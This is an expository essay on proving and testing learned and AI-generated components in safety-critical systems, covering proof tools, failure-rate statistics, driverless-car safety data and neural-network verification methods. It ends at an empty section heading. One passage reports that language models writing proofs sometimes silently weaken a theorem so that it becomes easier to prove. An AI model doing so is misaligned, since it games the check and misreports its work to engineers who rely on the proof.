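# Formal verification of learned and AI-generated components in safety-critical systems

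## Formal proof, safety-critical engineering and the two places AI enters

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematics to prove that a model of a system satisfies a stated property in every case the model allows. The property comes from a specification, which states precisely what the system must or must not do. The work has always been slow and few people have the skills for it, so engineers have mostly kept it for safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill people or do serious damage, and for a few other fields where errors are very expensive, such as processor design and cryptography.

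Artificial intelligence enters safety-critical systems in two ways. Some products contain a trained neural network, such as the software that picks out pedestrians in a car's camera image. Other products run no AI, but an AI model wrote part of their code or design. Proof applies quite differently to the two cases because of what a proof is and how engineers argue that a product is safe.

### Testing a program and proving it

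A small example comes from *seL4*, the paper in which the developers of an operating-system kernel of that name reported its formal verification:

```
if (x < y)
    z = x / y;
else
    z = y / x;
```

Here x, y and z are whole numbers, typically stored in 32 bits. Running the program with x = 4, y = 2 and again with x = 8, y = 16 executes every line and takes both branches, which testers call full coverage. Both runs succeed, but the program divides by zero when x = 0, y = −1 and when x = −1, y = 0.

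To prove the program safe, an engineer treats x and y as symbols and works out what each line requires. The second line runs when x < y and divides by y, which could be zero, since −1 < 0. The fourth line runs when x ≥ y and divides by x, which could also be zero. Dividing the most negative 32-bit number, −2,147,483,648, by −1 is also unsafe because the result is too large to store. If the engineer requires both inputs to be greater than zero, then y > x > 0 on the second line and x ≥ y > 0 on the fourth, so neither divisor can be zero or −1. This short argument covers about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs of inputs.

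The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Donaldson (2026) calls this "the obvious fact" in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, but he moved from proof to randomised testing about a decade ago because testing found real bugs in programs of millions of lines, which were too large for his proofs. Testing also runs the actual program on the actual processor, while a proof covers a model of them.

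Engineers also distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification is what the users and the surroundings need. *Formal methods*, an introduction by the verification company Galois, gives the example of a nuclear reactor's temperature monitor. The function returns "true" for any reading below 2,200 and "false" otherwise. Its specification states the same two conditions in logic, and a tool can prove that the function and the specification agree for every integer. But the function also returns "true" when a broken sensor reports −5,000 degrees. Someone who knows the plant has to decide whether that matters for its reactor and sensor. The seL4 project still tests its proved code, partly to confirm that the kernel's interface is the one its developers intended.

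### Three families of proof tool

Automatic solvers do the routine work that makes up most of formal verification. A SAT solver takes a formula built from true-or-false variables and searches for values that make it true. An SMT solver extends the search to formulas about numbers, arrays and other data. To prove a property, a verifier uses the solver to look for a case that breaks it. For the second line of the program above, the query is "x < y and y = 0", and a solver might return x = −1, y = 0. With the extra condition, the query becomes "0 < x, x < y and y = 0". No values satisfy this query, so the property is proved.

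Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, applies this to whole programs. The programmer states what must be true before and after each function runs, along with loop invariants (facts that hold on every pass through a loop), and the tool turns these into solver queries. The weakness is that proofs are brittle, and renaming a variable can make a proof that used to succeed run out of time. Donaldson cites engineers at Amazon Web Services who found that the problem grew with their code until it delayed releases.

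A model checker explores every reachable state of a system described as states and the steps between them. If a state violates the specification, the checker prints the path that leads there. This suits communication protocols and controllers, where several parts act at once and dangerous orderings are easy to overlook. The main obstacle is the number of states, which multiplies with each added component. Ten components with ten states each can make ten billion combinations, and an eleventh raises that to a hundred billion. Engineers reduce the number through abstraction, merging states that differ only in details they consider irrelevant. The drawback is false alarms, since the simplified model can misbehave in ways the real system cannot.

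A proof assistant uses a small program, the kernel, to check that each step of an argument written in a formal language follows by the rules of logic. The best known are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. They can express very intricate arguments, including ones about infinitely many states, but the human labour of writing proofs has limited their use. The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a person or a language model wrote it, which is why proof assistants now matter so much for AI.

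### What a proof rests on

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property it is built to check. No fully automatic tool can be both for programs with unbounded memory, because Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts. Tool builders in safety work usually give up completeness, because an unsound tool can pass a dangerous product, while an incomplete one wastes engineers' time with false alarms or "don't know" results.

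Real verification tools have both soundness and completeness bugs, and one kind can lead to the other. Donaldson and his colleagues tested commercial equivalence checkers, which chip designers use to show that a circuit matches a program and trust enough to sign off a design. They gave the checkers programs constructed to be equivalent to trivial circuits. When a checker wrongly reported that the two were not equivalent, which is a completeness failure, its output often included the incorrect value it had computed. The team could then often get the checker to "prove" that the program produced that value, which is a soundness failure. The vendors have since fixed the bugs.

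The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it seems to mean. It includes the proof checker, the model, the specification and the assumptions. The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, hardware, assembly code and start-up code were correct. Later work extended the proof to the machine code in some configurations, so the compiler no longer had to be trusted in those configurations. The developers worried least about the proof checker, since anyone who doubted it could write an independent one in a few hundred lines.

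Experience has supported that ranking. The seL4 project reports no functional defect in the proved code since the proof was completed in 2009, after more than 15 years of testing and use. Over the same period, it found small defects in every class of unproved code in the kernel (hardware assumptions, compiler assumptions and start-up code). These are the project's own findings, but outsiders had similar results when they tested CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the source program prescribes. By early 2011, they had tested it for about six years of processor time, and it was the only compiler they tested that had not been found to generate wrong code.

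### From hazard to approval

A safety-critical project starts with hazard analysis. Engineers list the conditions that could lead to death, injury or damage, and turn each into requirements. For a car, one hazard might be loss of braking on all wheels, and a requirement might be that no single electronic fault can cause it. Designers divide that requirement among the sensors, the wiring and the software. Verification produces evidence, by review, test, analysis or proof, that each part meets its share of the requirement, and a regulator, an assessor or the manufacturer decides whether the evidence is enough.

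Standards cover different parts of this path. *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016) compared six of them for the US transport department. DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software, starts partway along. It takes its safety requirements from the aircraft-level analysis, so good software work cannot make up for a hazard that analysis missed. The first edition of ISO 26262, the car standard, did cover hazards, but only those caused by malfunction, where a part fails to do what its designers intended. Van Eikema Hommes pointed out that two systems can each do what their designers intended and still be dangerous together. This objection is stronger for neural networks, because it is often unclear what their intended behaviour would be.

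No project can apply the strictest checks everywhere, so the standards assign each part an integrity level based on the harm its failure could cause. The level determines how much evidence the part needs.

| Scheme | Field | Grades, strictest first | What sets the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C levels | Airborne software | A, B, C, D, E | Severity of the failure's effect, from catastrophic (A) to none (E) |
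| SIL, from IEC 61508 | Industrial plant, and a basis for other fields | 4, 3, 2, 1 | How much the safety function must reduce the risk |
| ASIL, from ISO 26262 | Cars | D, C, B, A, then "QM" for ordinary quality management | Severity, how often the situation arises, and whether a driver could still avert harm |

Loss of braking on all wheels falls under ASIL D, while tail lights are typically ASIL A. In aviation, the grade determines which objectives apply, and Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* lists 71 objectives at level A, 62 at level C, 26 at level D and none at level E. Under *AC 20-115D* (2017), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, applicants should satisfy every objective for their software's level and submit the supporting records. Galois gives the example of an airline that might want proof for the flight controls but accept something cheaper for the seat-back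 entertainment.

### What proof cost before AI

The seL4 kernel was one of two projects that set a generation's expectations for formal verification. The proof covered about 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. *seL4* reports that the proof ran to 200,000 lines of Isabelle and took about 20 person-years, 11 on work specific to this kernel and the rest on reusable tools and libraries. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, puts the whole project at about 25 person-years, including design and coding.

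The proof step from the detailed design to the C code exposed 160 bugs. Testing, early use and static analysis (automatic inspection of the code without running it) had caught only 16 of them. But the proof was hard to maintain. One new feature, less than 5% of the code, broke assumptions throughout the proof and took about a person-year to re-verify.

CompCert took less effort, though still a great deal for a program of its size. An early version took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, of which about 6,000 were the compiler and 32,000 the proof of its correctness. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) gives later totals of 50,000 lines and four person-years.

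These figures are now out of date, at least for the labour of writing proofs. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) reports that a general-purpose coding agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a Coq library for reasoning about concurrent programs in which one lemma can take an expert days. The Coq kernel checked the proofs. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes a 7,800-line compiler proof that was produced in about 96 hours, with none of it written by hand. A comparable earlier proof had taken experts several months.

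Both results make the AI look a little more capable than it is. Human experts had already stated the Iris lemmas and put them in a workable order, and the compiler proof adapted a technique that its supervisors had invented for the earlier proof. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a blog post on the compiler work, also warns that models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove.

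*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that proving seL4's roughly 70,000 to 140,000 separate goals with AI agents would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million in model fees. This figure multiplies the number of goals by an average price of $12.60 per goal from other benchmarks, so it is a guess at the order of magnitude. Eleven years of a specialist's salary might, very roughly, come to the same amount. If so, the gain lies more in saving time and no longer needing very scarce specialists than in saving money.

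### Learned components and generated artefacts

A learned component is a part of the finished product, usually a neural network, that runs in use and whose behaviour comes from training on data. A generated artefact is code, a circuit, a control program or a physical design that an AI system produces and engineers finalise before use.

The usual safety argument is hard to apply to a learned component. In conventional airborne software, engineers trace each piece of code back to a requirement, so a reviewer can ask why it is there. A vision network may have 60 million weights, and no requirement corresponds to any one of them. It also lacks a specification, since nobody has defined "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. Developers instead have a finite set of labelled images. The range of possible inputs is also far larger than that of the four-line program. The number of distinct colour images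 of 1,000 by 600 pixels has more than four million digits.

Freezing the weights before release gives the verifier a fixed network to analyse, but these difficulties remain because the network still has no parts that a person can interpret. One workaround is to state a property of the whole vehicle, such as keeping a minimum distance from anything in its path, and work back to what the network must deliver. This requires a model of the road, the camera and the other drivers.

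A generated artefact poses a more familiar problem. Engineers can read AI-written brake-control code, trace it to requirements, test it and prove properties of it with the same tools they would use on a colleague's code. A valid proof holds regardless of what produced the code.

CompCert relied on this principle long before language models. Compiling involves assigning a program's many temporary values to the processor's few registers without clashes. The good methods for this are hard to prove correct, so CompCert's developers left that part unproved and added a small, proved checker that stops the compilation if an assignment contains a clash. The compiler's correctness therefore doesn't depend on the unproved part being reliable. An AI model can fill the same role, provided that a wrong answer can be defined as precisely as a register clash.

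## What testing can show about rare failures

Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so the obvious alternative to proving a vision network correct is to run it for a long time and count its failures. The rarer the failures must be, the longer the test has to run, and for the most critical systems it would take longer than anyone can wait.

### The arithmetic of a failure-free test

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. Its chance of running for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). An engineer who wants to show that the rate is no higher than λ chooses a confidence level C and makes the test long enough that a system failing at rate λ would have only a 1 − C chance of getting through it. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 1 − C and solving for T gives:

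T = −ln(1 − C) / λ

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the test must last three times the average interval between failures at the target rate.

The best-known target comes from aviation. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour for civil airliners. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Supporting the figure with 95% confidence takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 342,000 years for one unit or 342 years for a thousand units running day and night. If one failure occurs during testing, the required total rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

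The 95% means that a system worse than the target would pass the test at most one time in twenty, not that the system has a 95% chance of meeting the target.

The formula also assumes that the failure rate stays constant, that test conditions match real use, and that nobody changes the system. Repairing a system or retraining a neural network can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, so strictly speaking testing has to start over after either one. Testers also have to notice every failure, which is harder when a network mislabels an image than when a pump stops.

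### Attempts to shorten the test

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA examined the usual ways around this problem. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. At that rate, a single unit would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing, and 10,000 units running together would average 114 years before the first failure.

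A reliability growth model fits a curve to the falling failure rate as testers remove bugs, then extends the curve into the future. In data from an earlier experiment, one program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 0.98 after the first bug was removed to 0.0008 after the sixth. On the fitted curve, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target failure rate, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs in the experiment, the last bug that testers would have to remove would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

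Littlewood and Strigini explain why testing and fixing a program brings diminishing returns. Testers find and fix the faults that cause frequent failures early, so the remaining faults rarely cause failures, and fixing one of them barely improves the program. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. They also calculated that after t hours without a failure, a tester with no prior opinion of the program can give it a 50:50 chance of running another t hours without one. A thousand hours without a failure is therefore very little evidence that the program will run for much longer than another thousand.

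Hardware engineers reach very low failure rates through redundancy. Two units that each fail once in 100,000 hours will rarely fail in the same hour if they fail independently. Software versions written by separate teams don't meet that condition, because some inputs are hard for everyone and the versions tend to fail on the same ones. Experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite found that using separate versions improved reliability, but much less than independence would imply. Measuring how often the versions fail together would take a test as impossibly long as the one needed to measure a very low failure rate directly.

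Testing can show more about systems that rarely have to act. For a reactor's emergency shutdown system, the important measure is the chance that it fails when called on, and testers can call on it far more often than the reactor will. Supporting a rate of one failure in 10,000 demands at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 failure-free tests. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testers could reach even their one-in-a-billion target in 1.3 years. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs every second, so testing it this way would be no faster than real use.

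### The road record since 2016

The best-known application of the formula to AI is Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. At the time, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the US. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles per hour. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, or about 8.8 billion miles of driving. Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that driverless cars do no worse on injuries.

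Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has now driven about that far. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The US death rate has also risen. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (2026), by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all Waymo employees, puts it at 1.20 per 100 million miles in 2024. At that rate, the formula requires only 250 million miles.

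Even so, Waymo's driving record differs from the test that Kalra and Paddock described. Their figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, saying it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. The total mileage also combines many software releases, so the system changed during the test. Most of the driving was on city streets, while the national death rate includes motorways, lorries and motorcycles.

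The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes involving serious injury or death per million miles, 95% fewer than the 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its summary of the study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reports 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo, because US rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and no other company volunteered its mileage.

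These results reflect where the cars drove at the time. Scanlon and colleagues cite a study of a driverless service in San Francisco. The service began in areas with fewer crashes than the county average. After the commercial launch, the cars drove more in dense districts, and the crash rate that human drivers would have had on the same mix of streets rose to more than 30% above the county average. A safety record from the first period would have been of little use for predicting safety in the second.

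All of this evidence also came after the cars had started carrying passengers. Kalra and Paddock's calculation still applies to a new company that wants to prove its car safe before launch. One option is to launch in stages, starting with a small fleet and using its clean record to justify a larger one.

### Counting what engineers knew beforehand

The standard formula ignores what engineers knew before the test. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge by starting with a probability for each possible failure rate and updating those probabilities as results come in. But nobody can honestly give a probability for every possible rate, and when failures are very rare, the conclusion depends heavily on the probabilities engineers make up.

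Conservative Bayesian inference asks the engineer for much less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, start with a single statement of belief, such as "I am 90% confident that this car meets its design goal." Many sets of probabilities fit that statement, and the method uses whichever one gives the least favourable conclusion. Let ε be the failure rate the designers aimed for, θ the prior confidence that they achieved it, and p the higher rate that the test has to rule out. After n miles without a failure, the confidence that the true rate is no higher than p is at least:

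θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

A car's design goal might be a death rate 100 times lower than Kalra and Paddock's. With 90% prior confidence that it meets this goal, the car needs about 69 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than theirs. With 50% prior confidence it needs 273 million, almost the same as the standard answer, and with 10% it needs 476 million. The method is also very sensitive to failures. Zhao and colleagues assume a minimum death rate for any car, since a tyre can always burst, and give 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile as an illustration. With that minimum and 90% prior confidence, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion.

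The argument then depends on the basis for the 90% prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest building the car with a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings it to a stop, and keeping machine learning out of that subsystem so that engineers can verify it by conventional means. The prior confidence would reflect how often similarly verified systems have turned out to be free of dangerous faults. The proof would justify the prior, and the road miles would check it.

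Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a good development process alone could justify such confidence. If a method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, and there is no other evidence, their formula gives a one-in-twelve chance that the next one will fall short. They also pointed out that a thousand hours of testing can support a claim of a million-hour typical life only for someone who essentially believes the claim already. I find this second point more persuasive for 10⁻⁹ targets, but it matters less for driving, where feasible testing comes much closer to the target.

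Conclusions about rare failures also depend on how much detail the records contain. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can override a car's driving software. The monitor can fail by braking for no reason or by missing a real danger, and a log that records only "failure" doesn't show which occurred. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can still be dangerously overconfident. Even a detailed log leaves some cases unclear, because a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that the car needed to brake.

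### Making failures happen sooner

Simulators let testers create rare events instead of waiting for them. In importance sampling, testers make dangerous situations more common than in real life, then weight the resulting failures to correct for this. Suppose a child runs out between parked cars once in a million trips, and the testers make it happen in one simulated trip in ten. Each resulting crash then counts as 1/100,000 of a crash. In general, each failure's weight is the real probability of the situation divided by the situation's probability in the test, and the estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights divided by the number of tests.

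This can support a numerical failure rate with far fewer runs, but the rate applies only to the simulator. If a child really runs out ten times as often as the testers think, that part of the estimate is ten times too low. The estimate also leaves out any danger that nobody built into the simulator.

Simulation can expose an unsafe system more easily than it can certify a safe one. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a traffic simulator whose developers used it to test the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. In about 6,000 runs, they measured one crash every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate. The planner received perfect information about its surroundings, so faulty vision can't explain the result. A simulator doesn't have to be very accurate to show a gap that large. To show that a planner is slightly safer than a person, a simulator would have to reproduce,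 at close to their real frequency, events that occur once in several hundred thousand miles.

Adaptive stress testing searches for failures rather than measuring how often they occur. A learning algorithm controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor noise or the movements of another aircraft. It receives a reward for bringing the system closer to failure and a penalty for using improbable disturbances, so over many runs it learns to find plausible ways to cause an accident. Agogino's *AI Verification Tools* presents NASA's version, AdaStress, which needs no access to the system's internals and has found previously unknown failure conditions in a case study.

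Each failure that a search algorithm finds is real, at least in the simulator, and engineers can replay and study it. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, because the system may be safe or the algorithm may have looked in the wrong places. There is also no formula like T = −ln(1 − C)/λ to convert the search effort into a bound on the failure rate.

### Guarantees between test and proof

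Some methods combine a statistical test with a mathematical theorem. The theorem always holds, but it guarantees only a probability, and engineers have to estimate part of that probability from data.

Conformal prediction makes a network return a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Engineers set aside n labelled examples that the network didn't train on and give each a score for how badly the network did, such as 1 minus the probability it assigned to the correct label. They choose an acceptable error rate α and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off q is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a new image, the system returns every label whose score is no higher than q, and the guarantee is:

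P(the set contains the correct label) ≥ 1 − α

With 999 examples and an error rate of 1%, q is the 990th score. The guarantee holds because the new example's score is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 positions among the others. This requires the new example and the saved ones to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would make no statistical difference. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the network works or how good it is, though a poor network will return large, unhelpful sets.

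The 99% is an average over all inputs, so a system could meet it while finding only 80% of pedestrians at night, if night scenes were a small enough share of the total. Very low error rates also require many labelled examples. With fewer than about 1/α examples, where α is the target error rate, the cut-off falls beyond the highest score and the system has to return every label. An error rate of 10⁻⁹ would therefore take about a billion examples.

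Distribution shift, a change in the kind of inputs the system receives, breaks the guarantee. If engineers collect the examples in summer and the car drives in snow, nearly all the new scores may be higher than the old ones, and the sets may almost never contain the right answer. Engineers can correct for this by reweighting the examples, but only if they know how much more or less common each kind of input has become.

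Randomised smoothing addresses a different danger, in which a tiny change to an image changes the network's answer. The system makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and returns the label that the network gives most often. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the winning label with probability at least p, where p is above one half, then no change smaller than R can alter the result:

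R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and R is the straight-line distance between two images, with each pixel value as a coordinate. Engineers estimate a lower limit for p by sampling, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, often set at 0.1%.

The certified distance can be very small. With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. In a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels, raising every value by one step on the usual 255-step scale moves the image a distance of about 5.3. The certificate therefore doesn't cover a brightness change that nobody would notice, although it covers larger changes confined to a few pixels.

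The smoothing theorem still holds under distribution shift, such as snow, because it applies to one image at a time and requires no assumptions about where the image came from. But it guarantees only that the answer is stable. A network trained without images of snow may confidently miss a pedestrian in snow, and smoothing will then certify the mistake. The share of correct, certified answers that engineers measured on their test images also no longer applies.

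### What only tests can find

Every proof leaves a gap between the model and the real product. Bridge designers allow for this gap by making the structure stronger than their calculations require. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that software has no clear equivalent, because it tends to fail on particular combinations of events rather than under too much load. Running the real product is often the only way to discover that a chip overheats, a sensor drifts or a start-up routine leaves memory in the wrong state. The seL4 developers found their remaining kernel defects among the things their proof had assumed.

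Other people are also hard to model. Waymo's figures show 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers have, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes with other vehicles. Scanlon and colleagues cite an analysis of about 57 million miles, which found that driverless cars were also hit from behind in noticeably different ways from cars with human drivers. A proof about the driverless car's own behaviour would reveal this only if it included a model of how the driver behind reacts.

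Using a system can also reveal that a requirement was wrong from the start, a problem that proof can't fix. Early airbags could injure people who sat too close or in an unusual position, even when the bag inflated as its designers intended. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that airbag deployments had killed 320 people in the United States by the start of 2009, and that frontal airbags saved more than 50,000 lives there between 1975 and 2017. Manufacturers redesigned the bags after seeing what happened in real crashes.

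## Proving properties of a trained neural network

A neural network with frozen weights is a mathematical function, so a verifier can prove properties of its output for whole ranges of inputs. At the field's annual competition in July 2026, the best tool settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions about such properties, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Many of the questions were narrow, though, and a tool can only check properties that someone has expressed in terms of the network's inputs and outputs.

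### What a verifier has to prove

Call the network f, the set of inputs under study X and the set of acceptable outputs Y. The verifier has to prove that

f(x) lies in Y for every x in X

or else produce a counterexample, which is an input in X with an unacceptable output. For a collision-avoidance network, X might hold every situation in which another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, and Y every output except "clear of conflict". For an image classifier, X usually holds one photograph and all the images that differ from it by at most a small amount ε in each pixel value. Y then holds the outputs that still give the original label the top score. Researchers call this property local robustness.

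Each neuron in f multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. Everything except the activation functions is linear, and linear programming handles linear formulas easily (*Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks*, 2018). But each ReLU can be "on", passing its input through, or "off", giving zero, so in the worst case n ReLUs produce 2ⁿ separate linear problems (*Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, 2017).

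The same paper notes that the problem is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time on the hardest cases. A small construction shows why. Let a, b and c be logical variables, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "a or b or not c" is false only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, so ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. A network that sums one such neuron per clause outputs zero exactly when every clause is true. To rule out fractional inputs such as 0.5, the network also adds x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable x, which is zero only at 0 and 1. A verifier that can determine whether the total ever reaches zero can therefore determine whether any formula made of such clauses has a solution, which is a classic NP-complete problem.

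Networks trained for practical tasks are rarely this hard to verify, because many of their ReLUs stay on or stay off for every input in X. A verifier that can prove this for a given ReLU doesn't need to consider both cases.

### Bounds from intervals and straight lines

A network with two ReLUs is enough to show the main methods:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1

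Suppose that y must never exceed 2.5.

Interval arithmetic passes lower and upper bounds through the network. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so both ReLUs give between 0 and 2, and y ≤ 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. Reaching 4 would require x₂ = 1 in the first neuron and x₂ = −1 in the second, which interval arithmetic allows because it doesn't track that both neurons share the same x₂. In a deep network, the bounds get looser from layer to layer.

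Linear relaxation keeps more of this information by replacing each ReLU with straight lines. If a ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, the ReLU's graph never rises above the line joining its two ends:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

With l = −2 and u = 2, the line is z/2 + 1. Applying it to both neurons gives:

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The two x₂ terms cancel, which removes the impossible case that spoiled the interval bound.

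For a lower bound, any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU, but the slope affects how tight the bound is. Setting both slopes to 1 gives y ≥ 2x₁ ≥ −2, while setting both to 0 gives y ≥ 0, which is the true minimum. A real network has thousands of slopes. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, adjusts them by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights, and runs the calculation on a graphics processor (GPU). Other tools also preserve relations between neurons, by passing geometric shapes called zonotopes or star sets through the network.

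These bounds are all sound but incomplete. The relaxation allows y = 3, so it can't prove the true claim that y stays below 2.5.

### Exact encodings and branch and bound

Considering every combination of on and off gives the exact answer:

| First neuron | Second neuron | y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2x₁ | 2 |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| off | on | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

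The true maximum is 2, so the property holds. Larger networks have far too many combinations to list, and exact methods differ mainly in how they avoid listing them.

Mixed-integer programming gives each ReLU a switch d that can only be 0 or 1. For a ReLU with input z between −2 and 2 and output h, the constraints are:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 2d, h ≤ z + 2(1 − d)

Setting d = 1 forces h = z, and setting d = 0 forces h = 0. If the solver lets d take any value from 0 to 1, adding the last two constraints gives 2h ≤ z + 2, which is the same upper bound on h as in the relaxation. The solver can start from this easier problem and fix switch variables like d at 0 or 1, one at a time, until the answer is exact.

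An SMT solver can treat each ReLU as a logical choice between on and off. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced such a solver for ReLU networks, based on the simplex algorithm for linear programming. It first solves the linear part of the problem and, as *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent, then repairs them. It also derives bounds during this process, which often show that a ReLU is always on or always off. It considers the two cases separately only when the repairs fail.

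Branch and bound combines relaxation with splitting, and the leading tools now rely on it. In the example, the relaxation gives y ≤ 3, which is too loose to prove the property, so the verifier splits the first neuron. When that neuron is off, y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 2, which settles this half of the problem. When it is on, the best bound is still 3, so the verifier also splits the second neuron and gets a bound of 2 in both cases. The proof needs three cases instead of four. In a network with hundreds of ReLUs, settling a branch early can save an enormous number of cases.

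The β in α,β-CROWN refers to the way it uses splits. Each split adds a condition, such as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, which the tool includes in its bounds using multipliers that it also tunes. The order of splitting matters too. Davis et al. (2026) changed α,β-CROWN and Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to compare the effects of possible splits before choosing one, and both verifiers became consistently faster.

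A verifier can also split the input ranges. Splitting x₁'s range at zero lowers the example's bound from 3 to about 2.67, and further splits bring it closer to 2. This method works well for a network with five inputs but very badly for one with 150,000.

### ACAS Xu, the standard test

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Developers of a prototype trained 45 neural networks as a compact substitute for a large table of precomputed advice. Each network has five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and five outputs, which are scores for five pieces of advice, such as a turn to the left. The system follows the advice with the lowest score. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers, and each ReLU can be on or off, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations.

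*Reluplex* used these networks as its case study in 2017 and could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier tools. It defined ten properties. Later work checked the first four on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

In 2026 the competition allowed 116 seconds per problem, and three tools solved all 186, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. One of them, PyRAT from the French research institute CEA-List, took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 problems. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses linear relaxation without splitting, proved only 54 of the 139 true properties, so the other 85 needed splitting or a tighter bound.

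ACAS Xu suits verification unusually well. Its networks are small and public, and every input is a physical quantity, so an engineer can describe a dangerous situation with a few inequalities. Each counterexample is a specific encounter that engineers can replay. The software company MathWorks now uses the networks as a worked example for its customers.

The 2026 competition added monotonicity properties, which are harder, for the same networks. A monotonicity property compares a network's outputs for two different inputs, for example to check that a score never falls when an input rises. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50 monotonicity properties in the set. None of these results shows whether two aircraft would miss each other, because that depends on how they move after each piece of advice. VNN-COMP covers networks on their own, and Sasaki and colleagues run a complementary competition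 for networks in a feedback loop.

### How well the tools do

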